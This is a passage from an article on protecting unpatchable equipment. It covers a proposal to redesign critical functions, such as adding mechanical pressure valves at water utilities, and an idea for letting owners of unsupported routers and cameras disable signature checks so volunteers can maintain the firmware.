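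Equipment that nobody can patch may need a different kind of protection. Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, thinks Glasswing may give defenders more time but won't change their underlying contest with attackers. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, he proposes that operators identify the functions that must not fail and redesign them so that no digital attack can cause the worst outcomes. For example, a water utility could fit a mechanical valve that releases excess pressure whatever the controller does. The old controller would still be just as easy to hack, but an AI that took it over could do less harm.

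When makers of home routers and cameras end support for a device, they could issue a last update that lets the owner turn off the signature check by pressing a button on the device. Volunteers, who already maintain OpenWrt for many routers, could then use AI to maintain the firmware. This wouldn't help with devices whose makers have disappeared. Owners would also still have to install the new firmware, and many people struggle even to check for an update.
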